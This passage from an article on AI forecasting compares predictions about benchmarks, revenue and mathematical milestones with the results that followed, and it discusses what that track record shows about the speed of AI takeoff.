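| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
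| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

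The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but even its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

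These misses are not independent. Todd thinks many of his came from doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and other forecasters may have made the same mistake. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, the cautious forecasters would have looked better on several measures at once. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by this point.

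### What a track record can show about takeoff

Nearly all of these checks concern when AI would reach milestones that come before the end of takeoff. A forecaster can be right about those dates and wrong about takeoff speed. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. If coding is automated in 2028, Kokotajlo's date will have been closer, but no one will know yet whether takeoff will last one year or two.

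It is unclear whether takeoff has begun by Davidson's measure, which starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. AI that capable would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about 1% of that in July 2026. But revenue reflects what customers already use and pay for, not what AI could readily do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40% of working time was within AI's cognitive reach, which suggests a much later point on Davidson's scale.

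Takeoff models predict how AI's help with research will grow, so the actual growth is the most direct test of them so far. Under the AI Futures Model, the acceleration that its authors inferred in November had been very unlikely. If METR's central estimate is right, the model underestimated the speed of the early part of the process. That doesn't show that it also underestimates the speed of the later part, which depends on how research goes once AI has better judgment than any human researcher, and there are no data on that yet.

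Evidence can still arrive sooner than forecasters expect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speed within a year, but METR's report on Anthropic came out before the year was over. Checking a very fast takeoff as it happens would be harder. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, so a similar study begun at the start of a six-month takeoff would finish when the takeoff was more than 40% complete.
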